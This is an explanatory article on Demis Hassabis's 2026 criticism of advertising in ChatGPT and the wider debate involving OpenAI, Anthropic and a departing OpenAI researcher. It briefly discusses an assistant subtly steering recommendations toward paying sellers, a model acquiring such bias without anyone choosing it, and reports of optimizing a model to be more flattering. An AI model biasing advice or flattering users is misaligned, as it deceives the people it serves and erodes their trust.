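# Demis Hassabis's criticism of advertising in ChatGPT

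## What OpenAI announced and what Hassabis said in January 2026

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put advertising in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, questioned the decision the following week in interviews in Davos, Switzerland, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of political and business leaders. His remarks combined two questions. The first is whether an AI assistant, a chatbot meant to act for its user by answering questions, making recommendations and carrying out tasks, can carry ads and keep the user's trust. The second is whether a company that expects extremely capable AI within a few years would bother to build an ad business.

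At the time, about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. Google's competing assistant, the Gemini app, is separate from Google Search. It had passed 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once that month.

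Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He no longer runs the lab. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that on 5 August he became chairman of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. When he spoke at Davos, he still led the lab, which builds Gemini and belongs to a company that depends on advertising revenue. Storyboard18, a marketing news site, noted how odd it was for him to criticize ads from that position. Google knows the ad business as well as anyone, and unlike OpenAI, it can fund a free assistant with search ads. It also sells ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, but Hassabis's statements about Gemini covered only the app.

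### AGI, run rate and CPM

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. There is no agreed test for it, and companies define it differently. In an interview that week with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including those of the most exceptional people. It would have to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. He also required physical skill, which robots are far from having. He estimated that AGI by this definition was five to ten years away.

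Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* contrasted Hassabis's estimate with those of peers at OpenAI and Anthropic, who thought AGI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Fortune (2026) quoted him at Davos calling current systems "nowhere near" AGI. The gap reflects both different forecasts and different definitions of AGI, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. His view had changed by late May, when Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported him saying that AGI could come in four years or even sooner.

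The other two terms are business terms. An annualized run rate is revenue from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. A business that took in $250 million last month has a run rate of $3 billion, even if it took in almost nothing in the previous eleven months. Companies often quote run rates for new, fast-growing products, where last year's total would be uninformative, but a run rate is not actual revenue for a year, and it can mislead if the month was unusual.

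CPM is the price an advertiser pays for 1,000 showings of an ad (the M stands for *mille*, Latin for thousand). At a CPM of $20, a million showings cost $20,000 whether or not anybody clicks.

### The announcement of 16 January

OpenAI published its plan on a Friday, in a post by Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced both ads and the US launch of ChatGPT Go, a low-cost subscription that had reached 171 countries since the previous August. Go would cost $8 a month in the United States. OpenAI would start testing ads there in the coming weeks, for both free users and paying Go subscribers. The more expensive Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscriptions would stay free of ads.

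The ads would be labeled and appear below an answer, separate from it, when OpenAI had a relevant sponsored product or service to show. In one mock-up in Simo's post, ChatGPT answers a request for Mexican dinner-party recipes and shows a grocer's sponsored hot sauce beneath them. In another, a user planning a trip to Santa Fe sees a listing for desert cottages and can open a chat to ask questions about them before booking. Simo said users might see this second format "soon".

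OpenAI would choose ads based on the user's current conversation. It also promised that users could turn off personalization and clear the data it used for ads, which implies that it meant to draw on more than that conversation, though Simo did not say what else. OpenAI promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell users' data to them, but its own systems would still have to process a conversation to match an ad to it.

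OpenAI published five principles with the plan. The most important for the later dispute is answer independence, OpenAI's promise that advertisers do not influence what ChatGPT says. OpenAI also said that advertising would serve its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, that conversations would stay private from advertisers, and that users would have control over their data and always have some way to avoid ads. The fifth principle was that OpenAI would put trust ahead of revenue and would not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT.

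OpenAI worded some of these commitments more firmly than others. It said it would always keep ads separate and labeled, always offer an ad-free paid tier, and never sell data. For the test, it said it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom its systems predicted to be, and would keep ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. It also planned "to start" by placing ads at the bottom of the answer.

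The announcement drew an immediate reaction, partly because of its timing. Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, noted that Google had insisted two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) connected the decision to OpenAI's effort to diversify its revenue before a possible stock market listing. Interviewers asked Hassabis about the ads when he reached Davos.

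However, no ads had run yet, and Hassabis was judging a plan and a set of mock-ups. Simo had written, "We're not launching ads yet." Some coverage of Hassabis's remarks missed this. NDTV, for example, reported that he was surprised at how quickly OpenAI "has introduced" advertisements.

### Three interviews at Davos

The first interview with a firm date took place on Tuesday 20 January. Alex Heath, who writes the technology newsletter Sources, questioned Hassabis before a live audience at a venue near the forum for the series Sources Live. Heath published the exchange on ads the same day in *Google's AI boss* (Heath, 2026). "It's interesting they've gone for that so early," Hassabis said. "Maybe they feel they need to make more revenue." He added that Google did not have "any plans" to put ads in Gemini.

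The line about revenue is the sharpest in that exchange. When Heath released the full conversation the following week, he remarked in *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind* that the passage on ads had gone viral. But the line was a guess, qualified with "maybe", and Hassabis offered no figures. The longer quotation in 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind CEO reiterates ‘no plans’ for Gemini ads* is more careful in tone. Hassabis said Google was concentrating "first and foremost" on making a better assistant, and that people would want to be sure its recommendations were good for them and "unbiased and untainted". Mixing that with advertising "could work", he said, "but you just have to be very careful about how that's done". He thought there were many ways to do it badly.

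On Wednesday 21 January, Hassabis spoke to Ina Fried of Axios at Axios House. The word "surprised" comes from this interview, in which he said he was "a little bit surprised" that OpenAI had moved so early. He also said that Gemini had "no plans" for ads, and that Google would watch how users responded to ChatGPT's ads and felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions like that". He distinguished assistants from search, where a user's intent is clear, and said of how ads fit an assistant that "no one's really got a full answer to that yet".

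In his interview with Fried, Hassabis also said that commercial pressure in AI was "actually driving the right type of behavior". He was referring to corporate customers, who push AI companies for stronger guarantees on safety, security and the handling of sensitive data. People who use a free chatbot have much less of that leverage, so the remark is compatible with his criticism of OpenAI. He evidently objected to advertising in ChatGPT rather than to commercial motives in general.

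OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a panel in Davos on the same Wednesday that the company needed to "create a strong business model" to bring AI to the wider population (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stayed away from Davos (Kantrowitz, *AI Davos*, 2026).

Hassabis asked the most quoted question of the week, "why would you bother with ads then?", in a live recording of Kantrowitz's Big Technology Podcast at Davos, not in his interviews with Heath or Fried. The podcast's listing for *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026) gives a release date of Wednesday 21 January, and Kantrowitz wrote two days later that he had recorded the episode that week. The recording therefore took place no later than that Wednesday, and Hassabis may have asked the question before he spoke to Fried, or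 even to Heath.

A lightly edited text of the conversation followed on 29 January. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026) shows that the question arose in two stages. Early on, Kantrowitz reported that Altman had called AGI an under-defined term and wished everyone could agree that the field had more or less passed it and was now heading for superintelligence. Hassabis flatly rejected this. He did not want AGI to become a "marketing term for commercial gain", and he gave the demanding definition and five-to-ten-year estimate described above.

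Kantrowitz later brought up ads with a joke he had seen on social media: "these people are nowhere close to AGI if the business model is advertising". Hassabis replied, "I think those are tells," and said that "actions speak louder than words". He referred back to "Sam and others claiming AGI is around the corner" and asked why, in that case, anyone would bother with ads, which he called "a reasonable question to ask".

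An interviewer first suggested the argument about AGI as a joke, and Hassabis agreed with it. The word "tell", which in poker means an involuntary sign of a player's hand, suggests that OpenAI's conduct reveals a belief its executives do not state. Still, Hassabis spent only three or four sentences on the argument. In the same answer he said that Google had "no plans at the moment" for ads, "if you're talking about the Gemini app specifically", and he spent the rest of it on trust. He raised the worry about trust in all three interviews, but used the point about AGI as an argument against ads only in this one.

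Summaries of the exchange often have Hassabis calling OpenAI's move "ironic", but the word does not appear in his answer as Kantrowitz printed it, or in the remarks that Heath, Axios and 9to5Google quoted. It is a fairly loose paraphrase, because irony would be a mismatch between what OpenAI says and what it does, whereas Hassabis was suggesting that the mismatch is evidence of what OpenAI really thinks. Storyboard18 printed several of his remarks to Fried in wording that differs from Axios's, but Axios is the better authority because it conducted the interview.

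### What the headlines left out

Hassabis objected to the timing of ads in ChatGPT and the risk of doing them carelessly, not to advertising in chatbots as such. He told Fried that "there's nothing wrong with ads", that they had "funded much of the consumer internet" and, in the fuller quotation that NDTV carried, that "if done well, they can be useful". He had told Heath that ads in an assistant could work. Most headlines left out these concessions and reported only that he was surprised and that Google had "no plans" to do the same, so readers could easily think he opposed all chatbot advertising.

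His claim was weaker than the headlines suggested, and easier for a Google executive to defend. It also committed him to less, because he told both Heath and Kantrowitz only that there were "no plans" at present, and with Kantrowitz he limited this to one product. 9to5Google noted at the time that Google had never said Gemini would stay free of ads permanently. By early December 2026, Google DeepMind was recruiting a director to build them.

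## Why advertising may conflict with an assistant's job

Hassabis's worry about trust depends on what he expects assistants to become. In remarks to Heath that 9to5Google printed, he described a "universal assistant" that is personal to its user and "has a lot of knowledge about you". According to Search Engine Journal's *Why Google Gemini Has No Ads Yet*, he told Fried that assistants should become "the kind of technology that works for you as the individual" as they grow more powerful. People would consult such an assistant largely to avoid comparing options themselves, so they would have to trust its recommendations.

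Hassabis never set out the full argument, but his remarks contain most of it. An assistant that knows its user well and acts for them is useful only if it recommends what is best for them. If sellers pay the assistant's owner, the owner has a reason to favor those sellers. Users cannot easily check for this bias because they never see the answer they would have received without the payment. If they suspect it, they will also trust the honest recommendations less, and the assistant will lose most of its value to them and eventually to its owner.

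Advertising creates a conflict of interest because the assistant's owner can gain from advice that may not be best for the user. The conflict exists even if the owner never acts on it, just as a doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest before writing any prescription.

### How a small bias changes a recommendation

Suppose a user asks an assistant which vacuum cleaner to buy. Product A is worth 10 to the user and product B is worth 8, but B's maker pays the assistant's owner 3 for each sale. If the assistant counts each unit of its owner's income as w units of benefit to the user, A scores 10 and B scores 8 + 3w, so it recommends B once w exceeds 2/3. That is a heavy bias, and the user may well notice that B is a poor vacuum cleaner.

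If B is instead worth 9.9, the gap is only 0.1, and a weight of about 0.03 is enough to change the recommendation. In general, the assistant switches to B when w exceeds the gap in value divided by the payment. A slight bias would therefore appear first among near-equal options, where it is hardest to detect because independent reviewers might disagree about which product is better and the owner could defend either choice.

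By the same arithmetic, the user of an assistant with weight w never loses more than 3w of benefit in this example. At w = 0.03, that is less than 1% of what product A is worth, and many people would accept that loss in exchange for a free service. The maker of A is harmed much more, because it loses the whole sale despite having the better product. Its obvious remedy is to start paying too.

Reputation gives the owner some reason for restraint. Suppose each user who notices a bad recommendation leaves, costing the owner 100. If one user in ten notices when B is worth 8, the owner loses 10 on average to gain 3, so an honest recommendation is more profitable. If one in a thousand notices when B is worth 9.9, the owner loses only 0.1 on average to gain the same 3. Fear of losing users therefore deters gross bias much better than slight bias. The figures are invented, but this pattern should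 hold fairly widely.

In these terms, OpenAI's promise of answer independence is a promise to keep w at zero. The example shows why OpenAI could profit from breaking that promise slightly and why outsiders would have trouble finding out, but it gives no reason to think that OpenAI has broken it.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, give a formal account of that trouble. They define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

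P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u stands for the user's preferences, c is the conversation and π is the commercial intervention, such as a payment that changes how the model answers. The first term is the chance that the assistant recommends the product with the intervention, and the second is the chance without it. A user sees only one draw, from the first distribution. An auditor with access to the system could sample both, but detecting a small effect takes many samples. If a payment raised B's share of recommendations from 50% to 53%, the auditor would need more than 4,000 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting it.

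Naming a product is the easiest kind of influence to detect. Qiu and Mei list three others: framing a topic in a seller's favor, steering what the user does next, and shaping what the user wants over the long term. They write that users "cannot discount what they cannot perceive", and they cite experiments in which people often missed ads woven into a chatbot's text. Users have some defense. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding a short request removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models it covers, except for harmful products. However, users have to suspect bias before they think to add the request.

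As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented commercial system that auctioned places inside the generated text. The large companies kept ads visibly separate from answers. The vacuum cleaner example therefore describes something a company might be tempted to do, and critics of ChatGPT's ads need another reason to object to a labeled ad below an honest answer.

In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) model an AI company that sells both ads and subscriptions, and they treat advertising as lowering the useful share of what an assistant can do. Even if ads don't change the answers, users may rely on the assistant less, or may withhold details it needs because they don't want those details used for targeting. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalization. That is a minority,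 and they were predicting their own behavior. But the finding bears directly on Hassabis's hopes for a universal assistant, because such an assistant cannot work well for people who tell it little.

People may well keep using an assistant they trust less, as many do with social media. Forrester, a research firm, found that 83% of the people it surveyed would keep using free ChatGPT with ads, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous*. The last step of the argument, from lost trust to lost users, is therefore its weakest, at least while people use chatbots mostly for tasks whose results they can judge for themselves.

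Removing ads would not remove every conflict. Qiu and Mei's definition also covers a company that favors its own products without outside payment. An ad-free Gemini app could still steer people to Google's video, travel or shopping services, and users would find that just as hard to check.

### Whether search is different

Fried's interview also touched on Google Search, which has shown ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its results pages, since October 2024. Search Engine Journal quoted Hassabis as replying that search was a "completely different use case", because "we know what your intent is basically and so we can be helpful there". On this view, search users state what they want and an ad can help them get it. An assistant works on the user's behalf across many matters, most of which have nothing to do with buying.

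Commercial intent and conflict of interest are separate issues. Commercial intent means signs in a search or conversation that the user may want to buy something. A person who types "running shoes size 10" probably expects to hear from shoe sellers, while a person describing a divorce has not invited anyone to sell them anything. This is a good reason to find ads in search less intrusive, but it does little to resolve the conflict of interest. A user who asks an assistant to recommend a vacuum cleaner has clearly stated what they want, and an advertiser's payment could still influence the recommendation.

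The other idea is that an assistant takes over some of the user's choice. A traditional search page shows a list, with the ads marked, and the user picks from it. An assistant narrows the list to one or a few options, and an assistant that can book and buy things may not show the user a list at all. Hassabis's distinction is much stronger here, because a hotel that pays for the top spot on a search page still needs the user to choose it, whereas a hotel that influenced an assistant with permission to book would get the booking without that step.

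Chatbot use does not fit neatly on either side of this line. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reported from OpenAI's usage figures in October that about one in five consumer messages seek information, the use closest to search. Writing has a similar share. According to Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, practical advice leads the same data with 28.1% of requests, while writing has fallen from 34% to 21% since July 2024. Practical advice is a mixed category for advertisers, because someone who asks how to stop a tap dripping may need to buy a washer, or may only need to know which way to turn the valve.

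Southern (2026), in *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel*, reported in November that only 6.9% of ChatGPT conversations in a panel of American users showed an intent to purchase, and that most answers named no brand. This gives Hassabis some support, because about 93% of the conversations lack the clear intent that he thinks makes search ads helpful. But in the other 7%, users say what they want about as plainly as they would in a search box, so his reason for accepting ads in search would also allow ads in those conversations.

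A company that confined its ads to those seven would have little ad space to sell, which gives it a motive to show ads in other conversations too. In September, Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* that, among American desktop users, ads appeared in 47% of video gaming chats and were also becoming more common in retail conversations. Many questions about video games must be about how to play them, so the 47% figure suggests that ads had already spread beyond conversations with a clear intent to buy. It comes from different data than the 6.9%, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other.

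An experiment cited by Ji and colleagues found that disclosing an ad attached to a product users had explicitly sought reduced their trust in the AI, because they saw it as less neutral. This is a further difficulty for the distinction, because those users had a clear intent and, by Hassabis's reasoning, should have been the most receptive to an ad. If the result holds up, clear intent may make an ad more relevant without making the AI seem more honest.

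Google also shows ads in search products that do some of an assistant's work. According to Qiu and Mei, ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, inside AI Overviews. Ji and colleagues note that Google uses both the user's query and the text of the generated answer when it serves those ads. AI Mode also carries ads, and it gives someone comparing vacuum cleaners much the same help as the Gemini app does.

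Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out that Microsoft had supported ads in its assistant, Copilot, well before OpenAI put them in ChatGPT. Copilot's ads appear below the answer, and Microsoft uses the whole conversation in a session to trigger them. It introduces each ad with what it calls an "ad voice", a short explanation of how the ad relates to the conversation. Hassabis's distinction works well for a typed query and for a trusted agent that can spend money, but most shopping conversations fall somewhere between the two.

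### Anthropic's case for no ads at all

On 4 February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, took a stricter position than Hassabis, who was open to careful advertising. *Claude is a space to think* said that Claude would remain ad-free, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no product placements that users had not asked for. Anthropic thought that even labeled and separate ads would damage what it wanted Claude to be.

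Anthropic's first objection to advertising concerned the kinds of conversations people have with an assistant. People tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, and Anthropic's analysis of Claude's use found that an "appreciable portion" of conversations were sensitive or deeply personal, though it gave no percentage. Many others involved difficult work, where Anthropic thought an ad would feel out of place.

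Anthropic illustrated the problem with a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes such as stress, habits and the bedroom. An assistant that depends on ads would also consider whether the conversation offers a chance to sell something. The example is well chosen because the user wants to sleep and hasn't mentioned wanting to buy a mattress. OpenAI's ban on ads near health topics during its test might well cover this conversation, but Anthropic would presumably reply that OpenAI can drop such a rule whenever it wants.

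The second reason was that advertising gives companies an incentive to increase engagement, meaning how long people use a product and how often they return. This incentive exists even when ads have no effect on answers. At a CPM of $20, each ad shown earns two cents. If every answer carried an ad, a user who needed ten answers would bring in twenty cents, while a user who needed only one would bring in two. Anthropic observed that the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also warned that ad incentives could have unpredictable results, because researchers do not yet understand well how models turn the goals they receive into behavior. In the earlier example, a model might acquire a positive w even if nobody at the company chose one.

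OpenAI had promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, so the two companies agreed about the danger but not about whether a promise could contain it. Other ways of making money also create pressures. A subscription business wants people to come back often enough to renew, though each extra message uses computing power. Anthropic also charges many customers by usage, which rewards longer outputs, but those customers are largely businesses and developers that can see the bill.

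Anthropic's third reason was that advertising tends to expand once a company has built it into revenue targets. It acknowledged that formats in which users choose to see sponsored content might avoid some of its concerns, and that other AI companies might "reasonably reach different conclusions". Its policy is firmer than Google's "no plans", but Anthropic can still change it, and promised to be transparent about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the policy.

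The policy also permits commerce. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish, as long as the user, not an advertiser, initiates them. It did not say whether it would take a commission. If sellers paid commissions at different rates, the conflict in the vacuum cleaner example would arise again, even without ads.

### The Super Bowl campaign and Altman's reply

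Anthropic promoted the policy with four commercials in a campaign called "A Time and a Place", two of them for the Super Bowl on 8 February, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). The commercials were titled "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" and "Violation", and the tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In one commercial, a young man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer answers like a chatbot, asks for personal details, and then slips in an ad for insoles with a discount code.

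Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, called the commercial a "seminal moment" and attributed its force to therapy, an unspoken use of AI. Lichtenberg described that use as dominant, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures on writing and practical advice. The case against ads, however, requires only that such conversations be common. Television audiences were less impressed with the commercial, which ranked in the bottom 3% of Super Bowl spots for likability, according to Adweek figures that Gizmodo cited.

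Altman answered on the social network X on 4 February, before the game. He found the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI's most important principle for ads ruled out what they depicted. "We are not stupid and we know our users would reject that," he wrote (full text in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*, 2026). He was right that the plan was different, since OpenAI had proposed labeled ads below the answer and the trainer's plug comes in the middle of the advice. His claim that users would reject such ads is the argument from reputation, which is most convincing when the bias is as blatant as the trainer's.

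Altman did not respond to the points about intimate conversations and engagement, which also apply to ads kept separate from the chatbot's answers. Much of his post was about other grievances, including Anthropic's restrictions on who could use its coding product. OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, made a similar complaint: "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." Altman's more substantial reply was about people who cannot pay.

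### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

An objection from inside OpenAI followed within days. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years there helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, resigned on Monday 9 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI began testing the ads that week. Hitzig explained her decision in a New York Times essay, which the Indian news site DT Next republished.

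Hitzig worried that OpenAI would build ads on what users had told ChatGPT, though she did not consider ads themselves unethical and accepted that AI is expensive to run. Users had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God, partly because they believed they were talking to something with no hidden agenda. This had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", she wrote, and ads that draw on it could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent.

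This danger differs from the one in the vacuum cleaner example, where the payment distorts the advice. Hitzig's worry applies even if every answer is honest, because a company that knows what frightens a person can choose which ad to show them and when. OpenAI's launch terms gave her some grounds for worry. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, quoted the company as saying that it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. Advertisers would receive only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. That protects users from advertisers, but the profiling that Hitzig feared could take place entirely within OpenAI.

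Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's published principles. She thought later versions might not, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She pointed to Facebook as a precedent. It once promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies. Facebook later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes the company had presented as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig also cited reports that OpenAI already optimized for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering.

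The comparison with Facebook shows that such promises can erode, but not how likely OpenAI's are to do so. Battelle, who also saw a familiar pattern, noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add "additional formats, objectives and buying models". It used that right within eight months. *OpenAI is putting ads inside ChatGPT's image generation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the company was extending visual ads to image generation, with guardrails that judge whether a conversation is emotionally vulnerable. A new format breaks none of the January principles, and checking for vulnerability is a sensible precaution. But to run the check, OpenAI's systems have to infer a user's emotional state, which is the kind of knowledge Hitzig did not want an advertising business to have.

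### People who cannot pay

The main reply to these critics is that subscriptions exclude people who can't afford them. Altman wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", whereas OpenAI needed to reach billions who cannot pay for subscriptions. He added that ChatGPT had more free users in Texas than Claude had users in the United States. Hitzig partly agreed, noting that the top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month and that Claude had a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

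Altman's reply does not remove the conflict of interest. He treats it as an acceptable tradeoff, and someone who would otherwise have no capable assistant could easily be better off with a slightly biased one. His description of Anthropic was not quite fair, because Claude has a free version, and Anthropic said it was investing in smaller models to keep that version good and might introduce cheaper subscriptions. His argument also applies better to the free tier than to Go, whose subscribers pay but still see ads, although ad income may help keep Go cheap.

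Anthropic has since shown that an AI company can grow very large without ads. It reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, from metered use of its models and subscriptions (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). It made an operating profit in the second quarter but a loss over the half-year. Business customers can evidently support a free assistant on Claude's scale, but it is much less clear whether they could support one for ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of free users.

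Hitzig said it was a "false choice" that AI companies must either run ads or exclude people who can't pay, and she proposed three other options. Businesses that use AI to do work they once paid people for could pay a surcharge to fund free access, much as American telecom carriers pay into a fund for rural and low-income households. A company could run ads but give a board of independent experts and users' representatives binding authority over which conversations it may use for targeting. Or users could place their data in a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests, like MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may see their health records. She admitted that none of these would be easy. A company in a price war also has little reason to adopt any of them alone.

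Ji and colleagues put the access argument into a model, which supports Altman in part. Each consumer places a value θ, between 0 and 1, on the quality of an assistant. A company that sells only subscriptions looks at a corrected figure:

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

F(θ) is the share of consumers who value quality at θ or less, and f(θ) is how densely consumers cluster around that value. The subtraction accounts for richer customers' temptation to switch down to a cheap plan if it is good. The company provides no useful service to consumers for whom v is negative, even though they would pay something for it. If consumers are spread evenly, v is 2θ − 1, and the bottom half get no useful service.

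Ad revenue can make some of those people profitable to serve, but it leaves others worse off. In the model, plans with some ads become worse than they would be under subscriptions alone. Premium users then have a poorer alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues also find cases in which consumers as a whole do better under a moderate cap on advertising than under unlimited ads or a ban.

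The model assumes a monopoly, so it probably overstates how much ChatGPT could overcharge subscribers, who can switch to Claude or Gemini. It also assumes the company would offer nothing useful without ads or fees, but ChatGPT had a free version for years before it had any advertising. Under OpenAI's launch terms, free users could also turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day, an option missing from Altman's argument.

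## Why OpenAI chose advertising

Altman's point about people who cannot pay was also OpenAI's official reason for advertising. In January OpenAI wrote that access to powerful AI would shape whether the technology expanded opportunity or reinforced existing divides. It said ads would let more people use ChatGPT "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". Friar made the same case at Davos. According to Bloomberg Law, she described OpenAI's mission as AGI for humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay".

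The argument for advertising is that every ChatGPT reply uses computing power, and free users pay no subscription to cover it. Most websites, by contrast, spend almost nothing on an extra visitor. To take an invented figure, suppose an answer costs half a cent. At a CPM of $20, one ad earns two cents, so showing an ad with every fourth answer would cover the cost of unlimited free use. Without ads, the company has to cap free users' messages, give them a cheaper model or find the money elsewhere. Real costs vary a great deal between a one-line reply and a long research task.

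Free users make up the "vast majority" of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*. The exact share is less certain. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* noted after the January announcement that OpenAI had not broken down its users into free and paying.

The terms for avoiding ads follow the same logic. According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, free users who switch ads off get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers can't switch ads off, so to avoid them they must either downgrade to the free tier and switch them off there or upgrade to Plus or Pro.

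OpenAI broadened its explanation of what the ad money was for as the business grew. When the test began on 9 February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the Free and Go tiers needed "significant infrastructure and ongoing investment", and that ads would also help pay for more capable models. By 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) was describing advertising as "one pillar" of the company's business, alongside subscriptions, sales to businesses, and charges to developers who build on its models. The post still mentioned free access, but much of it was addressed to marketers. OpenAI had argued in January that ads would help small firms compete, and it now reported that small and medium-sized businesses made up a "material share" of the ad business, without giving a number.

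### The five principles and the exclusions

OpenAI published these principles with the January plan:

- **Mission alignment:** OpenAI pursues advertising "always in support of" its mission and of making AI more accessible.
- **Answer independence:** OpenAI does not let advertising affect what ChatGPT tells users. It bases answers on what is most helpful to the user, and always labels ads and keeps them separate.
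- **Conversation privacy:** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- **Choice and control:** Users can turn off personalization and clear the data behind their ads. OpenAI will "always offer a way to not see ads", including an ad-free paid tier.
- **Long-term value:** "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." User trust and user experience come before revenue.

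They differ in how much they rule out. Almost any profitable product could meet the first, since any income supports the mission. The last is much more demanding, but outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI meets it without seeing how the company trains its models and evaluates its product teams.

None of the five covers how OpenAI chooses among advertisers, which has changed. In February OpenAI wrote that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant ad first. By October its help page listed advertisers' bids alongside relevance. Most online ad systems work this way, and the answer above an ad can still be honest when advertisers bid for the slot. But users who remember the February description may think they are seeing the most relevant ad, when bids also affect which one appears.

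The help page repeats the January exclusions for the more expensive plans, users under 18 and sensitive topics such as health and politics. It also rules out ads in education accounts and in Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT does not add to its memory. OpenAI's software predicts who is under 18 from signs such as the age of the account, the hours at which someone uses it and the general topics they discuss. OpenAI accepts no political advertising. Companies selling health or financial services can advertise if they meet stricter criteria, but not beside sensitive conversations.

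In January OpenAI planned to test ads only on logged-in adults. By October the help page also covered people using ChatGPT without an account, whose ads must suit all audiences. Age prediction relies on account information, so it presumably cannot screen out a child who never logs in, and the rule that ads must suit all audiences has to protect that child instead. The wording on health also narrowed slightly, from "health" to "personal health". This may only be a clarification, but a general question about vitamins may or may not count as personal health.

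### Altman's change of mind

Altman had considered ads for years and mostly disliked them. He testified to American legislators in 2023 that he preferred subscriptions but would not rule out advertising, according to B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads*.

Altman made his best-known remarks a year later at Harvard. He said "I hate ads", calling this a personal bias, and described the combination of ads and AI as "uniquely unsettling". SmarterX, a company that blogs about AI in marketing, quoted the line that critics later used against him, "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us." Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) dated the talk to October 2024, but SmarterX placed it in May, which fits the campus visit reported in Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024).

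At Harvard, before OpenAI had any ads, Altman made a serious objection to them that was close to the one Hassabis made at Davos. He said ads had given the early internet a business model but "fundamentally misalign" the user's incentives with those of the company providing the service. He preferred to have richer people pay for ChatGPT so that others could use it free.

Altman later became more open to advertising. AdsMCP's *Sam Altman on AI, Advertising, and Privacy (2024–2025)*, a compilation that is a weak source for the exact order of events, quotes him saying that Instagram's ads had "added value to me". He still did not like ads much, but he could now imagine "some cool ad product" that would be a net win for users. Instagram's ads appear in a feed that people browse for entertainment, so his liking for them does little to address his own worry about relying on advice from a product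 that advertisers pay for.

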